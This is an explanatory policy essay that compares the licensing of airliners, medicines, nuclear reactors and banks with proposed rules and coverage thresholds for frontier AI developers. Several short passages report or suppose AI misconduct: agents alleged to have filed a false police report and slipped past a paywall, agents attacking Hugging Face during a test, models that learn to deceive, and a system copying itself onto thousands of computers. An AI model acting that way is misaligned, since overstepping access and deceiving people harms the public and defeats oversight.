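Britain's Comet, the first jet airliner, had a government certificate when it entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until it split. They concluded that the pressure changes on each flight had gradually cracked the metal, and engineers designed later airliners to resist such cracking.

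Accident investigators try to prevent the next crash rather than assign blame, and American law bars lawyers from using the official investigators' reports in lawsuits for damages. The findings often lead to new rules, including for aircraft already certified. After fuel vapour exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the FAA made manufacturers re-examine the fuel tanks of existing airliners. That requirement is still in the American rules (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*).

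Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. From 2021 to 2025, airliners, including propeller-driven ones, had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. At the 1959 rate, the 33.1 million jet departures in 2025 (Boeing, *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, 2026) would have produced more than three fatal accidents a day.

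Nobody knows how much of this improvement regulation caused. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of it to new technology in each generation of aircraft. But certification helped determine which technology airlines could use, so their effects are hard to separate. IATA reports that airlines on the register of its own safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. This suggests that audits help, though careful airlines may also be more likely to sign up.

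Countries could also learn more from accidents than they do. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. In Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, the figure was 19 per cent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. This usually works, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

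The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, based on a reading from a single sensor. It later changed the software to move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft didn't know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company had a financial reason to play down the differences from earlier 737s, because it had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

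A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It told pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

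The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design it first certified in 1967. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if its changes are so extensive that the FAA must re-examine almost the whole aircraft. This rule saves time when a change is small, but it also encourages companies to present large changes as small ones.

The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and by Boeing's count, no more had been lost by the end of 2025. Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The law kept this delegation because the FAA still needs the manufacturers' engineers. An AI regulator would probably need the developers' staff even more, since few people outside a frontier company have studied its models closely.

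### How a medicine gets approved

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as a syrup without testing it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A law passed the next year required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling it.

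Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, led to stricter rules. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking the company applying to sell the drug for better evidence that it was safe. As a result, it did not go on sale there, although the company gave samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

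Congress responded to thalidomide by passing the 1962 drug amendments. A company now needed the FDA's positive approval, and had to show through well-controlled studies that its drug was both safe and effective. This was a strange lesson to draw, because thalidomide was dangerous rather than ineffective, and the existing safety rules had already kept it off the American market.

A drug company pays for the tests of its own drugs and usually hires hospitals to run them. After laboratory and animal tests, it must tell the FDA before giving a drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. A typical first trial involves 20 to 100 people and looks mainly for dangerous side effects. A second trial, with up to several hundred patients, looks for signs that the drug works. The third usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.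 Most drugs fail during this process, and estimates of the share that reach the market range from about 8 to 14 per cent.

Even a trial with 3,000 patients can miss a side effect that harms fewer than 1 in 1,000. Monitoring after approval is therefore essential, and the FDA can withdraw a drug that proves unsafe or ineffective. It must normally offer the company a hearing first, which can take a long time. In 2019 a large trial found that Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Companies often withdraw drugs sooner themselves. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks, but by then the drug had been on sale for five years and millions of Americans had taken it.

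### Did the 1962 law do more harm than good?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 US drug law had left patients worse off overall. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law, but only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it. He also found little evidence that it had kept many useless drugs off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

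Later research partly supported him. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were less strict. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation probably reduced innovation, but much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Peltzman's argument was weaker on ineffective drugs. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of medicines it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,440 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for those products, and some had probably gone without a treatment that worked.

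The FDA was also able to approve drugs faster without asking for less evidence. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had taken away at most 56,000. Patients do die because of delay, as Peltzman thought, but some of the delay came from a shortage of staff.

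Developing a medicine is still slow and expensive. Estimates of the average cost of each approved drug, including spending on drugs that fail, range from about $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. Companies would have to spend much of that even without the FDA, since they need to know whether their drugs work. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some trials once the simulations are reliable, because AI may soon produce more good drugs than the present system can handle.

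### How a reactor gets approved

Nuclear power grew out of the atomic bomb, so Congress regulated it before any serious civilian accident. The 1954 law that let American companies own reactors also required them to have licences. For the next two decades, one agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed reactors since 1975.

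A company traditionally needs one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, though since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. It must show that the reactor can survive dangers such as earthquakes and a loss of cooling water. The company relies on calculations and tests of individual parts, because nobody can destroy full-sized reactors to test them. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check the work, and the agency keeps inspectors at every operating plant. If a plant becomes unsafe, the NRC can order it to shut down immediately, as it did at Peach Bottom in 1987.

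The calculations depend on whether engineers have thought of everything that could go wrong. A government study in 1975 estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in any year. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years when one partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was below 5 per cent. The accident could have been bad luck, but more probably the estimate was too low.

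At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply. The building around the reactor held in almost all the radiation, and people nearby received a smaller dose on average than a chest X-ray gives, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor by the same manufacturer. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators realised in time that the valve was open. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better control rooms, training and emergency plans, and began to study near misses systematically.

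No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power reactor. A widely used worldwide estimate, which includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, is that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Rules that lead countries to replace nuclear power with coal can therefore cause more deaths, as Sunstein warned.

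### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found that the real cost of building one rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He attributed most of the increase to stricter safety standards. These often changed during construction, so workers sometimes had to tear out pipes and cables they had just installed.

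The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is an extreme case. It cost about $6 billion but never sold electricity commercially. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a workable evacuation plan for the area around each plant, and local officials refused to take part in one because they didn't think evacuation was possible.

Other researchers give regulation a smaller role. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and on-site supervision, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise in the cost of building American reactors between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules added to those indirect costs, but so did poor management and falling productivity. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. South Korea licensed its reactors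 too, so licensing alone can't explain the rise in American costs.

The owners of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used a combined licence, issued by the NRC in 2012, that was supposed to make building easier. The reactors still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. The main contractor went bankrupt during the project, and much of the delay came from incomplete designs and badly made parts. But applying for approval can itself be very expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent about $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first application.

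Congress and the White House have tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the fees for reviewing advanced reactors and required the NRC to include the benefits of nuclear power in its mission, as well as the dangers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish revising its rules by November 2026. NRC staff completed their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 they had first scheduled.

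Supporters say these reforms remove waste, while critics worry that fixed deadlines and pressure from the White House will weaken the NRC's independence. Because serious accidents are rare, it will take years before anyone can judge the reforms by the accident record.

### Can regulators learn without a disaster?

Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, which killed 30,434 people on board, or about 47 per accident. Trial and error worked in aviation because society survived every accident. The aviation record is therefore good evidence for regulating companies whose products put many people at risk, but much weaker evidence about harms after which nobody could try again.

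Under a statistical rule of thumb, testers need about 3 × *N* attempts in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that failures happen less than once in *N* attempts. To show that fatal accidents happen less than once in 5.6 million flights, they would need about 17 million flights without one, which is how many the world's airlines make in just over five months. Suppose that society will accept at most one catastrophe per 10,000 years of work by each frontier developer. Ten developers would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show this with the same confidence. No regulator could wait that long, so regulators would have to rely on tests of the models, arguments about how they work, and evidence from near misses.

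Nuclear power is a better guide here because learning by trial and error was too dangerous for its regulators as well, but their record is mixed. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one per 10,000. Most modern reactors are probably safer than this average, but engineers learned how to make them safer partly from those accidents.

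A reactor accident is also far smaller than the worst AI disasters that people fear. Chernobyl made a large area uninhabitable, but the accident didn't spread to other countries' reactors. If an AI system copied itself onto thousands of computers, or helped someone release a contagious pathogen, it might not be possible to limit the harm by closing off an area, as the Soviet government did around Chernobyl.

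### Where AI doesn't fit

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agency approves** | A design | A drug for a stated use | A design at a particular site | Not settled |
| **Standard for the worst failures** | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each system failure | Benefits must outweigh known risks | Less than 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage | None agreed |
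| **When US companies first need permission** | Before the first test flight | Before the first trial in people | Before construction | No general federal requirement |
| **Usual time to reach the public** | 5–9 years | 7–8 years | Often more than a decade, with construction | Often months |

Testers can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions when asked a fixed set of questions, but they don't know how that count relates to the chance of a catastrophe once millions of people use the model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, refer to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". They recommend also collecting reports of harm after release, much as the FDA does for medicines.

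A frontier model is harder to test before approval than an aircraft because it has many more uses, such as writing software, giving medical advice and controlling other programs. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups alleges that AI agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts. Few safety tests would have looked for either. The range of uses matters less if the regulator concentrates on a few severe dangers. Medicines also have untested uses, though the problem is milder, since American doctors may and often do prescribe approved drugs for purposes the FDA never assessed.

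An AI model can do damage before its developer releases it, whereas a new airliner endangers few people until it flies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a thief could steal an unreleased model. A company might also use an unreleased model to build a more dangerous one. Approval just before release would come too late for these risks. Medicines and reactors are better precedents, because the law requires companies to get permission before they first test a medicine on people or start building a reactor.

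AI also changes much faster. If an agency took five years to review each model, the models would be obsolete by the time it approved them. Developers change models after release too, sometimes every few weeks, so a regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new review. If it reviewed only the large ones, developers would have the same reason Boeing had to describe a large change as a small one.

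### Amodei's aviation-style proposal

In June 2026 Amodei called for the United States to regulate frontier AI on the model of agencies like the FAA. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he no longer thought transparency laws were enough. He had supported those laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and stricter rules might have missed the most important risks. He considers aircraft, cars and medicines the best comparison "at least at the current stage", because all are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

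His company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would require the largest developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results, report serious incidents within 15 days, and issue a full report on their risks every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the models and the unredacted reports would then publish its own assessment.

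Anthropic's framework offers several options for stopping dangerous models. Under one, a government agency could act if a developer hadn't published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the evaluator or the developer found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

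This option is weaker than the rules for aircraft. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA approves it, but a developer could release a model without a regulator's permission. The evaluator would mainly review a report that comes out every six months, so the public might use a new model for some time before an outsider assessed it.

One of the safeguards suggested to keep the agency from overreaching would also stop it from acting on its own judgement of the risk. If the evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who recognised the mistake could do nothing. Anthropic proposes some protection against lenient evaluators, such as rating them and assigning the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests that the government could eventually do the evaluations itself.

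There is good reason to limit the licensing agency's power, because an agency with wide discretion could favour companies that pleased the president. The Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic in June, and officials had also considered compulsory licensing like the FDA's, according to the Institute for Law & AI. To reduce the risk of favouritism, Anthropic would require the agency to treat similar models alike and let developers appeal quickly to a court.

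### Is it too early for an AI version of the FAA?

Many critics say nobody yet knows how to do the tests such an agency would rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a rival plan from OpenAI, which contains far more about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would measure it. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist". An agency that approved models based on poor tests might even make people less safe by giving them false confidence.

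Aviation regulators began certifying aircraft before the science was mature. The Commerce Department issued its first type certificate in 1927, when engineers knew far less than they do now about why aircraft crashed. Certification gave the government a reason to pay for research, and the standards improved over decades. An AI agency could start the same way, though it might not have decades to improve its standards. At first, it could ask for evidence on a few dangers that testers understand fairly well, such as whether a model can break into computers, and refuse approval only when that evidence was bad.

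Kapoor and Narayanan would still prefer to spend the effort on resilience. Anthropic partly accepts this in its framework. The whole second half is about preparing for biological and cyber attacks, wherever the capability to carry them out comes from.

Amodei's proposal was also far stricter than most of what American politicians were considering. A draft bill released that month would have required large developers to publish safety plans and get a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that followed the industry's existing practices became law.

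### Do all other dangerous industries need permission?

Makers of airliners, new medicines and nuclear reactors aren't allowed to regulate themselves, but makers of some other products that can kill people are. The four non-profits that sued five AI companies in November were therefore too broad in claiming that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products", as Hindustan Times quotes their lawsuit.

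Unlike aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, most software needs no government approval before use. No agency approved CrowdStrike's faulty update before it disrupted hospitals and airports. Regulators do check software in aircraft and many medical devices, but a company needs no approval to sell a hospital an operating system or a security program.

Under a 1994 American law, manufacturers of dietary supplements don't have to prove that their products are safe or effective before selling them. The FDA can ban a supplement only if it shows that the product is dangerous. Researchers estimated in 2015 that supplements send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year.

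Amodei groups cars with aircraft, but cars don't need government approval before sale in the United States. The government sets safety standards, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Officials test some models afterwards and can order recalls. European countries require approval first. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966, when Congress authorised the standards, to about 1.3 in 2023. Safer roads, seat belts and campaigns against drink-driving also contributed, but a dangerous product can evidently become much safer without approval before sale.

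The non-profits could reply that none of these products could kill everyone. Biotechnology comes closer. When scientists first learned to move genes between organisms in the 1970s, some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976, but these bound only laboratories that received federal research money, and private companies followed them voluntarily. American companies that make DNA to order also screened orders for dangerous sequences for years before the government required it.

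Voluntary screening doesn't prove that self-regulation is safe, since one careless supplier could sell a sequence that all the others had refused. AI developers already face some regulation. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest of them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But they don't need permission to build or release a more powerful model, and in that respect the law treats them much more like software companies than like aircraft manufacturers.

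## How do laws decide which firms are large enough to regulate?

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a very large AI model and earn more than $500 million a year. This cut-off is a coverage threshold, meaning the size, spending, reach or compute above which a rule applies. Lawmakers can set a threshold so low that it burdens harmless developers, or so high that it leaves out dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition of a frontier model therefore has to change as the technology does.

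### Regulate the use, the model or the firm?

Lawmakers have to choose what to measure before they can set a threshold. A rule can apply to a use of AI (such as hiring), to a model above a certain size, or to the firm that builds the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, as an example of regulating how AI is used. It would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

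Rules about uses also come too late for some dangers. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, the bank that buys it is unlikely to notice and may be one of the victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses need their own rules, but think such rules are a poor way to deal with the worst risks from frontier AI.

The best-known American attempt to regulate AI models was California's SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and legislators later added the condition that this computing cost at least $100 million. Without that condition, the bill would have covered a growing number of ordinary models as computing became cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

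### Why training compute became a poor guide

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model is trained on. The formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047, although V3 performed about as well as some of the best American models of the time.

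No research had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. The number was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, on the assumption that more training compute would make models more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this assumption weakened almost immediately. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has longer to think, and training compute doesn't measure that time. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

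Developers were also changing how they trained models. At first, about 99 per cent of the computing went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. By 2025, observers thought 10 to 20 per cent went into later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. These stages can make a model much more capable with relatively little computing.

Training is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted that jurisdictions would treat such cases differently, and to some extent they have. The EU AI Act counts the computing that produces artificial training data. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data, so a developer could reasonably reach different totals for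 the same model.

Any compute threshold that lawmakers set today will probably cover the largest new models. But it will also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and it will miss small models that perform well by using more compute to answer each question.

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. But a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for the ability. Developers also often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have finished training it, and by then some of the danger has already arisen.

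### The case for regulating firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate firms than models. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They chose the figure only as an illustration. Lawmakers would seldom need to change the threshold, because the list of firms at the frontier changes much more slowly than the list of models.

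A rule aimed at firms can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a method for training models cheaply, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might run hundreds of small models that together can do more than a single large one. It might also own a capable model with no information about pathogens and a weaker one with a lot, which could be dangerous only when combined.

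Regulating the firm also avoids defining what counts as a new model, so a developer has less reason to present a large change as a small one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer would report regularly on whatever it was building and disclose any major step between reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

American law regulates medicines as individual products but supervises each bank as a whole. A pill doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it, but a bank's savings accounts can quickly become unsafe if the bank makes bad investments. Frontier AI is closer to banking, because developers keep changing models that people already use.

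A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, in fields such as banking and labour law, and it would be hard to hide among five to ten well-known firms. The sample law's definition of advanced AI is vaguer. It depends partly on whether the AI's abilities are comparable to "typical human cognition", which lawyers could argue about for years. The $1 billion condition makes this less of a problem, because few companies that spend so much on AI could plausibly claim to be doing something else.

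### What if a small firm builds something dangerous?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes a similar criticism that more efficient training could let smaller models acquire worrying abilities without reaching the threshold. The objection applies at least as much to a threshold based on a firm's spending or revenue.

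How much it matters if a law exempts small firms depends on how much of the total risk they create. Suppose ten large developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and 1,000 small ones each have a 0.001 per cent chance. Safety rules would cost each firm $20 million a year and halve its risk. The rules would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year at each large firm but only $500,000 at each small one, far less than the cost of complying. Exempting the small firms would leave about a tenth of the total risk unregulated and save $20 billion a year.

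If powerful models became much cheaper to build, regulating small firms could quickly become worth the cost too. That would happen once each small firm's chance of causing a disaster passed 0.04 per cent. At 0.05 per cent, the small firms together would pose five times as much risk as the large ones, so a law that covered only large firms would miss most of the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for a world like that. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build the dangerous systems, a second set of rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who may own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They would also spend heavily to protect critical infrastructure, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

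A more modest answer is to set a lower threshold for the most dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A threshold that low would cover some university laboratories as well as companies, so it makes sense only if the duties are light.

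### The bank that was just below the line

Congress has already had to choose a size threshold for banking, where one firm's failure can hurt many others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter rules for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more cash and other assets they could sell quickly, and pass stress tests showing they could survive a recession. Regional banks complained that the rules were meant for Wall Street. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told a Senate committee that banks like his did not pose systemic risks.

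In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion in assets. It let the Federal Reserve apply such rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion if the Fed saw a reason to, but in 2019 the Fed chose fairly light rules for most of them.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from about $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Most of its customers were technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which fell in value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits because it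 feared runs on other banks. The bank was below the $250 billion line, but officials had decided that its failure could endanger the whole financial system.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to deal with basic risks. It also found that the Fed's supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it promptly fix the problems they did find. It concluded that the lighter rules adopted after 2018, together with pressure on supervisors to be less assertive, had made supervision less effective.

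The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. That would have been a clear warning. The review said stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but did not claim they would have saved it. Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, denied that they were to blame.

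The lower threshold would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, but its assets were only part of what made it dangerous. Its customers knew one another and could move their money within hours, so they all rushed to withdraw it at once. The bank had also grown so fast that it was still moving from one set of rules to another when it failed, and its first full stress test under the new rules was not due until 2024.

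An AI company can grow even faster. SB 53 measures a developer's size by its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue grows from almost nothing to $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't face the heaviest duties until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would apply sooner, because it counts planned spending.

### Europe's line at 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission can change the figure if the population rises or falls by 5 per cent or more. Once the Commission designates a platform as very large, the company has four months to start assessing the risks its service creates for society, such as the spread of illegal content. It must also take steps to reduce those risks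 and pay for a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover.

The number of users is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with the audience, such as those from a faulty algorithm that promotes false medical advice, but it is a poor measure of how badly each person could be hurt. Zalando, a German online clothes shop, went to court after the European Commission put it in the same group as Facebook and YouTube. It argued that far fewer than 45 million people used the part of its site where other businesses sell their goods. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it, because Zalando couldn't show which of its 83 million users had seen only its own products.

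Telegram, a messaging service that European officials often criticise for carrying extremist material, said in early 2024 that it had about 41 million users in the EU, just under the threshold. An extremist forum with 50,000 members is far below it. Services below the threshold still have to follow the Act's ordinary rules, but not the ones for very large platforms.

### What do the AI laws cover?

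The main AI laws combine these approaches. The table compares four of them with the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026.

| | Who is covered | Harm defined | Main duties | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules** | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates, partly for their reach | Large effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, rights or society | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model's withdrawal | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
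| **California SB 53** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
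| **New York RAISE Act** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | Same figures as California | Register, publish a framework and model reports, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus independent audits | Outside auditors check compliance each year | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
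| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Largest developers: over $500 million a year from AI or $1 billion on AI research, in its June framework | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control | Test models, publish plans and reports, admit outside evaluators, report incidents | Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model | Not law |

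New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it in 2026 to match California's law more closely. A new office will oversee developers there, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and a research centre at a state university will independently evaluate their systems. The lawyer Jonathan Tam reports that Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and that Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and how companies report risks internally.

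The safety framework that California requires of developers must cover the company as well as its models. Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025) explains that a developer must describe how it protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and assesses the risks of using its models extensively inside the company. Whether the law applies depends on a model's size and a firm's revenue, but many of the duties concern how the firm behaves, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

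### Which thresholds track severity, and which track reach?

A compute threshold is meant to track severity, because a more capable model could do more damage. The number of users tracks reach, and revenue partly does too, since a company with many customers usually earns more. Research spending is closer to a measure of severity, because it reflects what a company is trying to build rather than how many people use it. Revenue also indicates whether a company can afford to comply, which is a good reason to use it but is unrelated to danger.

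Four invented companies show how much the choice of measure matters. The first is an established developer with a huge model, billions in revenue and 100 million European users. The second is a new laboratory that has spent $1.5 billion on research and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but has no customers yet. The third runs a chatbot with 80 million European users on a small, cheaply trained model. The fourth is a biology start-up whose small model can help design viruses.

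| | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Over $1 billion in research spending | Over 45 million EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Established developer** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **New laboratory** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Popular chatbot** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Biology start-up** | No | No | No | No |

The new laboratory may be as dangerous as the established developer, but it would avoid California's heaviest duties until it earned enough money. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish some information about any model it released. None of the four thresholds covers the biology start-up, although it might be the most likely of the four firms to help someone cause a pandemic.

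The EU can deal with some of these gaps because it doesn't rely on a compute threshold alone. The Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP after considering its abilities and reach. The Act presumes high reach if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that it is not dangerous enough to count. This flexibility makes coverage fairer but harder to predict.

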